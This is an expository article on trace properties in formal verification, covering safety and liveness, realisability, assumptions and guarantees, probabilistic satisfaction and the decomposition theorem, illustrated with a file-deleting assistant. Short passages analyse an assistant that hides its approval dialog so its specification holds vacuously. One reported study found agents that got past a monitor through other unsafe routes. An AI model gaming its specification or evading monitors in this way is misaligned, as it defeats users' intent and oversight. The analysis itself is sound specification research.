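# Trace properties: specifying acceptable agent behaviour as a set of state sequences

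## States, traces and specifications

A trace property is a set of state sequences that computer scientists use to specify how a system ought to behave. Each sequence, or trace, describes one complete history of the system and its surroundings, and the set contains exactly the histories that count as acceptable. An agent behaved acceptably on some occasion if the trace of that occasion is in the set. The idea grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s on proving programs correct. Researchers now apply it to robots, to reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from numerical rewards) and to software agents built on language models.

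### Basic terms

A *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. The *state set*, S, is the fixed set of all possible states. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do at a given step, such as issuing a delete command. The *environment* is everything else that influences the next state; for a program that manages files, that means the user, the disk and the operating system. A *trace* is a sequence of states, one per time step, and is infinite unless stated otherwise.

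A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on what has happened so far. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models an environment with random transitions between states, where the probability of each next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action u. A *reward function* assigns a number R(s, u, s′) to each transition, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that gives a high total reward on average.

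A policy alone does not determine which trace occurs, because the trace also depends on the environment. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) studies several software agents that carry out a business process together. The environment has its own strategy, and only the combined strategies of the agents and the environment determine a single trace. In an MDP, the environment's responses are random, so one policy can produce many traces. We therefore need a further definition of when an agent satisfies a specification, built on the definition for a single trace.

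The definition for a single trace is short. Write S^ω for the set of all infinite traces σ = s₀s₁s₂… over S. A *specification* is a subset P of S^ω. A trace σ satisfies P, in symbols σ ⊨ P, exactly when σ ∈ P. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give this definition under the name "property". Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, defines a property as something that assigns true or false to every infinite sequence of states, which comes to the same thing, since one can collect the sequences marked true into a set. He also stresses that any sequence of states counts, whether or not some system could produce it. S^ω therefore includes absurd histories, and a specification sorts those along with the rest. (Other authors write "execution", "behaviour", "run" or "play" for roughly what is here a trace.)

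### The file assistant

Consider an assistant that looks after a user's files and sometimes deletes them. Its state set has four members:

- w: the assistant is waiting;
- r: a request has just come or is still open;
- a: the user has just approved a deletion;
- d: the assistant has just deleted a file.

P_safe is the set of traces in which no d occurs unless an a has occurred since the latest r, or since the start if there has been no r. P_live is the set of traces in which every r has a w somewhere after it. The full specification P is the intersection of the two. In terms of positions, σ belongs to P_safe when, for every i with s_i = d, there is an earlier j with s_j = a and no r between them. It belongs to P_live when, for every i with s_i = r, there is a later j with s_j = w. (P_safe is an example of a safety property and P_live of a liveness property, the two basic kinds of specification.)

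Four traces show how the test works.

- r a d w w w… satisfies P. The only deletion comes after an approval, with no new request in between, and the request has a w after it.
- r d… breaks P_safe at its second state, whatever comes next. Continued as r d w w w…, it still satisfies P_live.
- r a a a… breaks only P_live. Nothing gets deleted, so P_safe has no complaint to record, but the assistant never returns to waiting.
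- w w w… satisfies P. It contains no d and no r, so neither condition has anything to apply to.

The last of these shows that an assistant that nobody ever asks for anything satisfies P in full. Both conditions are if-then statements, so a trace in which the "if" part is never true satisfies them. As worded, P_safe also lets one approval cover any number of deletions until the next request, so r a d d d w w w… is in P.

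To see how much P_safe excludes, we can count how many of the 4³ = 64 traces of length 3 contain no unapproved deletion. We sort the acceptable beginnings into two groups, according to whether an approval is standing, meaning that an a has occurred and no r has come since. If no approval is standing, w and r change nothing, a creates an approval, and d is a violation. If an approval is standing, w, a and d leave it standing and r cancels it. So each beginning without a standing approval has two acceptable one-state extensions in its own group and one in the other, while each beginning with a standing approval has three in its own group and one in the other.

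| Length | No approval standing | Approval standing | Acceptable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2·1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 3·0 = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2·2 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3·1 = 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 2·5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 3·5 = 20 | 35 | 64 |

Of the 64 traces, 35 satisfy the specification. Counting the failures confirms this. All 16 traces that start with d fail. Another 8 first violate the specification at the second state, with w or r, then d, then any of the four states. The other 5 first violate it at the third state, where d follows one of the two-state beginnings that leave no approval in force (ww, wr, rw, rr, ar). That makes 16 + 8 + 5 = 29 failures, and 64 − 29 = 35.

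The share of sequences that P_safe allows falls as traces get longer, to 125 of 256 at length 4 and 450 of 1,024 at length 5. These figures count all sequences equally, so they do not measure how often a real assistant would violate P_safe.

### Combining and comparing specifications

Specifications are sets, so set operations can combine them. The intersection P of P_safe and P_live contains the traces that satisfy both. *Traces Properties* (Rival, 2025), a university lecture on program verification, expresses the correctness of a small array-summing program as an intersection of three requirements. The program must terminate, not crash, and compute the right sum.

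The union of two properties contains every trace that satisfies at least one of them. P_safe ∪ P_live admits both r d w w w… and r a a a…, and excludes only traces that violate both properties, such as r d d d…. That union would make a poor specification, but rules that contain an "if" are also unions. For example, the rule "if the user ever approves a deletion, a deletion happens at some point" is the union of the set of traces with no a and the set of traces with a d.

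The complement of P in S^ω is the set of violations. The complement of P_live contains every trace with at least one r that no w follows, even if the assistant handled a thousand earlier requests correctly. Membership has no degrees, so a trace with one unapproved deletion is outside P_safe just as a trace with a million is.

If P₁ ⊆ P₂, then whatever satisfies P₁ also satisfies P₂, so P₁ is the stricter specification, and Rival calls it the stronger property. For example, the rule "never delete anything" allows only traces without a d. All of these are in P_safe, so the rule is stricter than P_safe. At length 3, the rule allows 3³ = 27 traces. P_safe allows those and eight more, which are adw, adr, ada, add, awd, aad, wad and rad. These eight include the one that a user who wants a file deleted would presumably hope for.

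Many pairs of specifications cannot be ranked by strictness. P_safe and P_live, for example, each contain traces that the other lacks. The least strict specification is S^ω, which every trace satisfies, and the strictest is the empty set, which is useless because no trace satisfies it. Rules that pick out the same set of traces are the same specification, even if they are worded differently.

### What the states have to record

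A trace contains only states, so a specification can depend only on what S records, which usually leaves out actions. Suppose the assistant issues a delete command without approval and the command fails. No file disappears, the request stays open, and the trace is r r w w w…, the same as if the assistant had simply waited. No subset of S^ω can separate the two cases, because they are the same element of S^ω. Forbidding the command itself, and not only the loss of the file, requires including the action in the state, for example by making each state a pair of the current situation and the last action. With three possible actions, the four states become twelve.

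In De Giacomo and colleagues' work, each moment of a trace lists the facts that hold at that moment, including the agents' current actions. In their running example, a traveller marks a travel expense as internal or customer-facing, and a manager or an expense handler then deals with the claim. Because each moment includes actions, a rule such as "if the traveller marks the expense as internal, a request for executive approval comes next" is an ordinary condition on traces. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, keep actions separate from states, and their "runs" alternate between the two.

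The size of a step is a choice too. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) lets the user decide which operations count as indivisible. Updating a variable may be treated as a single step, or split into a read and a write if a second process might interfere between them. For the assistant, deleting a folder of a hundred files could be one d or a hundred, and this choice would change what a limit on the number of deletions means.

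### Labels

So far the specification and the system share one state set. This is awkward in practice because a specification written over one state set has no meaning over a different one. For example, the state of an assistant on a laptop includes the whole folder tree and the conversation with the user, while the state of an assistant on a company's shared drive also includes everybody's access rights.

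The standard remedy is a labelling function L, which maps each detailed state to the set of propositions true in it. The propositions come from a short, fixed list, and each is either true or false in any given state. A detailed trace s₀s₁s₂… then yields the label sequence L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, and the specification is a set of label sequences. Alur and colleagues call such specifications abstract because they are defined without reference to the states and actions of any one system. The same set can be used to judge both assistants if each has its own L.

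For the file assistant, three propositions are enough: *request*, *approved* and *deleted*. The state w corresponds to the empty label, and r, a and d to the labels with one proposition each. However, three propositions allow 2³ = 8 labels, and the other four raise questions that did not arise in the four-state version. For example, if *approved* and *deleted* first become true at the same moment, whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the approval came in time. Labels also omit information on purpose, so the specification treats two detailed states with the same label as interchangeable. This is harmless when the states differ only in the colour of an icon, but it can be a problem when they differ in a fact that matters and no proposition represents it.

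### Runs that stop

Because every trace in S^ω is infinite, Alpern and Schneider represent a session that ends by repeating its final state forever. Lamport represents a system that halts in the same way. The session r a d w becomes r a d w w w…, which is in P. A session that shuts down after r a becomes r a a a…, which is not in P. This seems right, since the assistant quit with a request still open.

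The convention of repeating the final state works less well when a state describes an event. A session that ends with r a d becomes r a d d d…, which literally contains a new deletion at every step. The session still satisfies P_safe, since one approval covers all the deletions, but it would wrongly fail a rule of "at most one deletion". Adding an explicit end state fixes this. The expense process of De Giacomo and colleagues has one and stays in it after reaching it. A few requirements are incompatible with repetition however the states are arranged. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable x takes different values in any two successive states, which no run that ends in endless repetition can satisfy.

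The alternative is to admit finite traces. Rival lets a property contain both finite and infinite traces, so termination is the set of all finite traces. De Giacomo and colleagues note that research on business processes also more commonly uses finite traces, but they use infinite ones because the results they need on several interacting agents exist only in that form. They add that every formula of the finite-trace logic has an equivalent in the infinite-trace logic, computable in polynomial time, so the choice makes little difference for requirements written in the finite-trace logic. Both conventions assume that the run is over, so neither covers a record that stops at r a while the assistant is still working, since a w may still follow.

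### The final state and the path

P_safe distinguishes the sessions r a d w and r d w because it depends on the whole sequence of states. A condition on the final state alone could not distinguish them, since both end in the same state, with the assistant waiting and a file gone.

Checking every state in isolation is not enough to enforce P_safe. Rival distinguishes properties given by a set of allowed states from properties given by a set of traces. For the file assistant, a set of allowed states either includes d, so r d w wrongly passes, or excludes it, so r a d w wrongly fails. Adding the relevant history to the state solves this. If a yes-or-no variable records whether an approval is standing, as in the count above, P_safe becomes the condition that no state combines a deletion with "no approval standing". Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess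 Programs*, describes such history variables as a regular tool of program proofs.

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues distinguish "goals-to-be", which describe a state the agent wants to reach, from "goals-to-do", which are sequences of actions. They criticise the agent programming languages of their day for offering only goals-to-do. A set of traces can express a goal-to-be by including every trace that reaches a suitable state. It can also express a goal-to-do by including the traces that contain the prescribed actions in order, provided that the states record those actions.

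Program specifications first dealt with the final state. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving that a program can stop only with a correct result and that it does stop. Lamport recalls that this did not fit the programs he was writing in the 1970s, which ran several processes at once and were mostly never supposed to stop. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) therefore generalised Floyd's two properties to safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must. He pointed out that one could define an execution as a sequence of states, but preferred to work from axioms without a formal concept of execution.

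In the same year Pnueli made sequences of states central. His model consists of a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He thought it general enough for robots and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps. He observed that halting is abnormal for an operating system, and that correctness means every request eventually gets a response. P_live has this form. Alpern and Schneider's 1985 paper defined a property as a set of infinite state sequences in order to make "liveness" precise. In their definition, a program also defines a set of sequences, and the program has a property if every sequence in its set belongs to the property.

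## What it means for an agent to satisfy a specification

An agent may be able to produce some traces that belong to P and others that do not. For example, a file assistant that checks for approval only on weekdays can produce both r a d w w w… and r d w w w…, so whether it satisfies P_safe depends on how we extend the definition from one trace to a whole agent. The three usual ways are to require that every trace the agent can produce lies in P, to require that the agent's choices keep the trace in P whatever the environment does, and to ask how probable it is that the trace lies in P.

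### Every trace in P

T(A) is the set of traces that an agent A can produce in its surroundings. Under the inclusion definition, A satisfies P exactly when T(A) ⊆ P. Alpern and Schneider's definition for programs has this form, and so does Rival's. An agent fails P if it can produce even one unusual trace outside P, so the weekend-forgetting assistant fails P_safe. It also fails the complement of P_safe, because its weekday traces contain no violation. An agent can therefore satisfy neither a specification nor its complement, although a single trace always satisfies one of them.

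Removing behaviours preserves satisfaction. If T(A) ⊆ P, and B can produce only some of A's traces, then T(B) ⊆ T(A) ⊆ P. A developer can therefore verify a model that leaves a choice open, such as whether to delete or decline after an approval, and the result holds for every version that settles the choice. Removing behaviours here means removing whole traces. Removing an ability is different because it can add new traces. For example, suppose an assistant's only trace is r w w w… and we take away its ability to return to waiting. It now produces r r r…, which lies outside P_live.

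If T(A) is empty, A satisfies every specification, including pairs that contradict each other, because the empty set is a subset of every set. This can happen by accident. If traces must be infinite and every path through a model reaches a dead end, the model has no traces, so it satisfies both "no file is ever deleted" and "some file is deleted". To rule this out, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that every state has at least one successor.

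### Whatever the environment does

T(A) depends on what we assume about the environment. If we assume the user approves every request, then T(A) contains no trace in which a request stays open forever. The strategy definition lets the environment make any move. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which the agent controls some propositions, the environment controls the rest, and they take turns setting them forever. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the other player's moves so far.

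An agent strategy *enforces* P if the resulting trace is in P against every environment strategy. For a given strategy, this is the same as inclusion with an unrestricted environment. P is *realisable* if some agent strategy enforces it, and *reactive synthesis* is the task of constructing such a strategy from P. Realisability is a feature of the specification, not of any one agent. It is stronger than *satisfiability*, which requires only that P contains at least one trace. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, point out that satisfiability is enough for a closed system, which has no inputs, but an open system needs realisability.

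The difference matters for a file assistant that cannot decline requests. Suppose the moves are as follows.

- In w, the user decides whether to make a request.
- In r, the assistant can delete the file at once. If it holds back, the user decides whether to approve (a) or leave the request open (r).
- In a, the assistant can delete the file or hold back.
- After d, the assistant returns to w.

Suppose the user makes one request and never approves it. The assistant violates P_safe if it deletes the file anyway, and violates P_live if it waits, because the trace is then r r r…. So no strategy enforces P, although P is satisfiable because it contains r a d w w w…. Each half of P is realisable alone, since never deleting anything enforces P_safe and deleting at once enforces P_live. If the assistant can also go straight from r to w, P becomes realisable, because the assistant can decline every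 request.

The user's plan here, to ask once and never approve, is what *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) calls a counter-strategy, an environment strategy that leads to a violation whatever strategy the system uses. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) contains nearly the same case, in which a process sends a request to an arbiter, a component that shares out access, and then a signal that the specification depends on never comes.

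Deciding whether a specification is realisable can take a lot of computation. For specifications in temporal logic, Aminof and colleagues and De Giacomo and colleagues both place this among the hardest problems whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Assumptions and guarantees

People often weaken an unrealisable specification so that the agent must meet a guarantee G only if the environment meets an assumption E. As a set of traces, the weaker specification E → G is the union of G and the complement of E. For the assistant that cannot decline, let E be the set of traces in which every r is later followed by an a, and let G be P. The strategy of waiting for approval, then deleting, then returning to w now enforces E → P. Either the user never approves some request, which breaks E, or every request is approved and the trace is in P.

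E has to be chosen carefully, as Chatterjee and colleagues found while specifying hardware. In a simplified version of their case, every request must eventually receive a grant, but no grant may directly follow a *cancel* signal or another grant. The environment can block all grants by sending *cancel* at every step. Assuming that *cancel* never comes would make the specification realisable, but a system built on that assumption would ignore the signal. It is enough to assume that every request is followed by some later step without *cancel*. If the step of the request itself can also count as the step without *cancel*, the assumption is too weak for a system that has to produce its output before it reads the input. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that there is sometimes no unique weakest assumption.

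A more serious problem is that the agent may be able to make E false. Suppose the assistant controls the dialog box in which the user approves deletions. If it never shows the box, the user cannot approve, every request stays open, and E is false. The trace r r r… then satisfies E → P, so the assistant meets its specification without completing any requests.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players. They also give a formal example in which the environment must make infinitely many requests, but after each one must wait for a grant before making another. In return, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because it makes it impossible for the environment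 to meet both of its obligations.

An agent can benefit when an assumption fails, even if it did not cause the failure. Let E₁₀ require the user to approve within ten steps of every request. If the user once takes eleven steps, E₁₀ is false for the whole trace, and the assistant can delete every file on the disk without approval and still satisfy E₁₀ → P. In general, E → G is false only when E is true and G is false. Bloem and colleagues argue that a desirable system should also try to meet its guarantees when the assumptions fail, and should help the environment meet the assumptions where it can.

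One remedy is to restrict E. Chatterjee et al. and Aminof et al. both require that the environment have a strategy that enforces E whatever the agent does. The dialog-box case fails this test because the user can't approve through a box that never appears. If the user follows a strategy that enforces E, the assistant can satisfy E → P only by achieving P. But the test only establishes that such a strategy exists, and real users may not follow it. An assistant that asks for confirmation forty times a day may lead its user to stop answering, and E → P then holds because E is false, whether or not the assistant achieves P.

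Another remedy is to change the meaning of the implication. Bloem and colleagues describe a version in which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. In their example, refusing all grants no longer satisfies the specification, because the system misses its one-step deadline before the environment has violated any assumption. If the guarantee requires only that a grant come eventually, there is no deadline to miss, and refusing all grants satisfies the specification again.

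De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a fallback for goals that no strategy can enforce. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment strategy and better against some. For the assistant that cannot decline, holding back forever is not best-effort. It achieves P only if the user never makes a request, whereas waiting for approval and then deleting achieves P in that case and also with every user who always approves. Hiding the dialog box is not best-effort for the same reason.

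### The probability of an acceptable trace

If the environment responds at random with fixed probabilities, as in an MDP, we can measure how well a policy π does by J(π) = Pr(trace ∈ P). We cannot compute this by adding up the probabilities of the traces in P, because there are uncountably many infinite traces and each one typically has probability 0, like any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses.

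The calculation starts from finite prefixes of runs. At each step, we multiply the probability that π chooses the action by the probability that the environment then moves to the next state in the prefix. The product over all steps is the probability that a run begins with that prefix. Alur and colleagues call the set of all infinite runs that share a given prefix a *cylinder*. Berthon and colleagues cite a standard theorem of measure theory by which the probabilities of the cylinders determine a unique probability for every set that we can build from cylinders by taking complements, countable unions and countable intersections.

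P_safe and P_live are both sets of this kind. P_safe is the intersection, over all n, of the sets "no unapproved deletion in the first n states". These sets shrink as n grows, so Pr(P_safe) is the limit of their probabilities. For P_live, take positions i < j and consider the set of traces with s_i ≠ r or s_j = w. Membership in this set depends only on the first j + 1 states. For a fixed i, the union of these sets over all j > i is the set of traces in which position i causes no failure. P_live is the intersection of these unions over all i.

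Suppose an assistant deletes a file without approval on 1 request in 1,000, independently each time. The probability that it still satisfies P_safe after n requests is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.90 after 100 requests, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. This probability approaches 0 as n grows, so if the requests never end, the assistant violates P_safe with probability 1. The same is true of an assistant that errs on 1 request in a million, although its probability of satisfying P_safe after 1,000 requests is 0.999. Over endless requests, J is therefore the same for a careless assistant and a careful one if both err at a constant rate, but their probabilities of satisfying P_safe over a fixed number of requests differ.

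An assistant that could err on any request can still have a positive probability of never violating P_safe if its error rate falls fast enough. If errors are independent, with probability 1/4 on the first request, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the assistant satisfies P_safe forever with probability 1/2. An error rate per request does not determine J unless we also know how the errors depend on each other. Suppose 1 installation in 1,000 is faulty and always deletes without approval, while the others never do. For an installation picked at random, the error rate on any given request is again 1 in 1,000, but P_safe now holds over endless requests with probability 0.999.

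*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the *safe success rate* for agents built on language models, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while its whole trace satisfies the safety requirement. In one study it reports, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding illustrates how much a figure for single actions can differ from a figure for whole traces, though Dantas and colleagues warn that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

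### Sure, almost sure and optimal

There are several standards for saying that a policy in an MDP satisfies P.

- *Surely*: every trace that the policy can produce is in P.
- *With probability 1*, or *almost surely*: J(π) = 1.
- *With probability at least p*: J(π) ≥ p.
- *As probable as possible*: no other policy has a higher J.

Sure satisfaction does not depend on the probabilities. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) stresses that a sure objective must hold even on executions with probability 0. Berthon and colleagues treat the environment as an adversary here, so sure satisfaction is the definition for strategies applied to an MDP.

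The table below applies these standards to one policy, which waits for approval, deletes the file and returns to waiting. The assistant cannot decline requests, and only the user's behaviour differs between the rows.

| User | Surely | Probability 1 | Probability at least 0.9 | As probable as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves at the first opportunity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Approves with probability 1/2 at each opportunity | no | yes | yes | yes |
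| Makes one request, approves at the first opportunity with probability 0.6, otherwise never | no | no | no | yes |

If the user decides by tossing a coin, a request is still open after n opportunities with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the trace r r r… has probability 0. The policy can still produce this trace, which is outside P_live. Whether this matters depends on how far we trust the model. If the user's decisions really are independent coin tosses, nobody will ever see the bad trace. If the user might go on holiday, the probability of 1 for satisfying P_live is an artefact of the model, and only the sure standard would have exposed the problem.

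The two standards can also conflict. Suppose the assistant can again decline requests, the user still tosses a coin, and we want P to hold surely and the first request to end in a deletion with probability 1. An assistant that gives up after n opportunities satisfies P surely and deletes the file with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. This probability approaches 1 as n increases, but an assistant that never gives up can produce r r r…, which violates P, so no single policy achieves both aims. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses "almost-sure" for cases where one strategy reaches probability 1 and "limit-sure" for cases where only a family of strategies approaches it. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) gives a similar example with clocks, in which a system can reach its target with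 probability 1 only if we tolerate a trace of probability 0 on which it makes infinitely many attempts within a finite time.

The last row of the table shows that an optimal policy can be far from satisfying P. If the user does not approve at the first opportunity, the assistant can either delete the file without approval or leave the request open forever, and both violate P. Deleting the file before the user has had a chance to answer also violates P. Waiting is therefore optimal, because no policy can do better than its J = 0.6, but it still fails 40% of the time. Conversely, a policy can meet a threshold without being optimal. If the assistant deletes the file after only 5 in 6 approvals, and otherwise does nothing forever, then J = 0.5, which meets a threshold of "at least 0.5".

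*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes a general pattern that explains the 0.6. For a broad class of specifications, the highest possible J equals the highest probability of reaching a state from which the agent can satisfy the specification with probability 1. In the example, that state is a, and the user alone decides whether the assistant reaches it.

Removing some of an agent's behaviours preserves inclusion, but it can make the agent fail a probability threshold it met before. For example, if the user makes one request and never approves it, the waiting policy produces only the trace r r r…. The policy could already produce this trace with the user in the last row, but J falls from 0.6 to 0. The threshold depends on the whole set of traces and their probabilities, so it cannot be checked one trace at a time.

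Maximising J can also permit behaviour that few users would want. Once the user in the last row has failed to approve, the trace can no longer be in P, so nothing the assistant does afterwards affects J. A policy that then deletes the file without approval also has J = 0.6, so it is as optimal as one that keeps waiting. We can rule out the deleting policy by splitting the specification and requiring P_safe surely and P_live with probability at least 0.6. The policy that keeps waiting still meets both requirements.

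Berthon and colleagues show that a policy may need unlimited memory to meet requirements of this mixed kind. In their example, the policy works in rounds and tries to reach a certain state in each one. If it fails, it uses a fallback once and starts the next round. The fallback ensures that one requirement holds surely, but using it infinitely often would break the other requirement, which must hold with probability 1. The policy therefore makes round i long enough that its chance of failing in that round is below 1/2ⁱ. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the policy uses the fallback only finitely often. The policy needs unlimited memory because the rounds must keep getting longer.

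## Safety and liveness

If the file assistant produces r d, it has violated P_safe, and nothing it does later can change that. If it produces r a a a a, it has not yet violated P_live, and it never will if it goes back to waiting and stays there. Alpern and Schneider used this difference to define safety and liveness exactly, and proved that every specification is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

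### The definitions

Let S* be the set of finite sequences of states. For a trace σ, let σ[i] be its first i states. For a finite sequence α and a trace β, let αβ be α followed by β. A *bad prefix* of P is a finite sequence α such that αβ ∉ P for every trace β.

P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix:

∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β ∈ S^ω: σ[i]β ∉ P.

P is a *liveness property* if it has no bad prefix, so every finite sequence has some continuation in P:

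∀α ∈ S* ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ P.

P_safe is a safety property. Any trace outside it contains a d with no standing approval, and the sequence up to and including that d is a bad prefix, because nothing later in the trace can add an approval before it. The shortest bad prefix is d alone, and r d is also a bad prefix. The 29 sequences of length 3 found to violate P_safe in the earlier count are the bad prefixes of that length. Each of the other 35 can be extended to a trace in P_safe by appending w w w….

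P_live is a liveness property because adding w w w… to the end of any finite sequence puts a w somewhere after every r. It is not a safety property, because r a a a… violates it without having a bad prefix. The full specification P is not a liveness property, because it has the bad prefix r d, and it is not a safety property, because r a a a… also violates it without a bad prefix.

In Lamport's informal description, safety requires that something bad not happen, and liveness requires that something good happen. Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment, but the good thing need not. For example, "the assistant is waiting at infinitely many positions" is a liveness property, yet there is no moment at which the assistant has achieved it.

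They also considered stricter definitions of liveness. One requires that putting any finite sequence in front of any trace in P gives another trace in P. P_live would fail, since a a a… satisfies it and r a a a… does not. They rejected this definition because a guarantee that every request eventually gets a response should count as liveness. They argued that no broader definition could be right either. If some α had no continuation in P, then α would itself be a bad thing that P rules out, making P partly a safety property.

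An *invariant* is a simpler kind of requirement, which Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, defines as a condition on each position of the trace separately. "Never delete anything" is an example. Every invariant is a safety property, because the first forbidden state completes a bad prefix. P_safe is a safety property but not an invariant, because any set of allowed states that admits r a d w w w… also admits r d w w w….

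### When two traces are close

We can also describe safety and liveness geometrically. Let the distance between two different traces be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of states before they first differ, so traces that share a long prefix are close. The traces r a d w w w… and r a a a… agree on their first two states, so their distance is 1/4.

In this topology, a set of traces is *open* if it is a union of the previous section's cylinders, each of which contains all traces with a given prefix. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, and *dense* if it contains at least one trace from every cylinder. Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with observing that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. Under their definition of liveness, the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

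Both facts follow from the definitions. If P is a safety property, each trace outside P has a bad prefix, and the cylinder of that prefix lies outside P. The complement of P is therefore a union of cylinders, so P is closed. The same steps in reverse show that every closed set is a safety property. Liveness means that no prefix is bad, or equivalently that every cylinder contains a trace in P, which is the definition of a dense set.

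A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. P_live is not closed, because the traces r w w w…, r r w w w…, r r r w w w… and so on are all in P_live but converge to r r r…, which is not. P_safe is closed. If a limit had an unapproved deletion at position i, all traces close enough to it would share its first i + 1 states, including the deletion, so they would not be in P_safe either.

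The *closure* of P, written cl(P), is the set of traces whose every prefix begins some trace in P. It is the smallest closed set that contains P, or, as Rival describes it, the strongest safety property that is weaker than P. P is a safety property exactly when cl(P) = P, and a liveness property exactly when cl(P) = S^ω. The only property that is both is therefore S^ω itself, which admits every trace. This also follows directly from the definitions. If some σ were outside P, σ would have a bad prefix by safety, and that prefix would have a continuation in P by liveness, which is a contradiction.

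Intersections and finite unions of safety properties are also safety properties. The intersection of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property, because it can be empty. "From some point on, the assistant is always waiting" and "from some point on, a request is always open" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition for this reason.

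Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, connect such conflicts with denial-of-service attacks. In their example, Alice wants every question answered, while Bob wants there to always be an unanswered question. Over the finite histories they use, each goal is a liveness property and the complement of the other. Whatever has happened so far, Bob can achieve his goal by asking another question, and Alice can achieve hers by answering it.

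### Specifications decided in finite time

A bad prefix shows that a trace violates P. A prefix can also show that a trace satisfies P, if all continuations of that prefix are in P. P is open exactly when every trace in it has such a prefix. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses the terms *co-safety* and *guarantee* for open properties. "The assistant deletes a file at some point" is open, because every continuation of a prefix containing d satisfies it. It is not closed, because no prefix of w w w… rules out a later deletion. P_safe is closed but not open, because however many correct deletions the assistant has made, it can still receive a new request and delete a file without approval.

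If P is both closed and open, finitely many steps of any trace are enough to decide whether it satisfies P. For example, "no deletion in the first ten states" is decided after ten states at the latest. In an example from Pavlovic and Seidel, the only possible events are 0 and 1. The set of histories that start with 0 and the set of histories that start with 1 are complements, and both are safety properties.

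If S is finite, a single deadline N works for all traces. A prefix is undecided if it has continuations both inside and outside P. If no single N worked, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. Every prefix of an undecided prefix is also undecided. Since there are finitely many states, infinitely many undecided prefixes start with the same state. Infinitely many of those also share a second state, then a third, and so on. These states form a trace whose finite prefixes are all undecided, which contradicts the assumption about P.

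With infinitely many states, there may be no fixed number of steps after which every trace can be judged, even if each trace can be judged in finite time. For example, states could be natural numbers, and a trace starting at n could be acceptable exactly when its state n steps later is even. Each trace can then be judged after n steps, but n has no upper limit.

### The decomposition theorem

Every specification P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Write cl(P)ᶜ for the complement of cl(P) in S^ω. The theorem is then

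P = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ).

The equation itself takes three lines:

1. cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ) = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ cl(P)ᶜ), by distributing the intersection over the union.
2. The right-hand side equals cl(P) ∩ P, since no trace is both in a set and in its complement.
3. This equals P, because P ⊆ cl(P).

cl(P) is a safety property. If a trace σ is outside cl(P), it has a prefix α that begins no trace in P. Every trace that begins with α is therefore outside cl(P), so α is a bad prefix of cl(P).

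Finally, P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in it. If α begins some trace in P, that trace is such a continuation. Otherwise, every continuation of α lies in cl(P)ᶜ.

*Probably Safe or Live* (2014) proves the same formula for trees of probabilistic behaviour, and *Higher-Dimensional Automata in Geometric Logic* (2026) recovers the decomposition in a more abstract setting.

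For the file assistant, cl(P) = P_safe. Since P_safe is closed and contains P, it also contains cl(P). Conversely, any prefix of a trace in P_safe can be continued with w w w… to give a trace in P, because the continuation adds no deletion and leaves no request open. Every trace in P_safe is therefore in cl(P).

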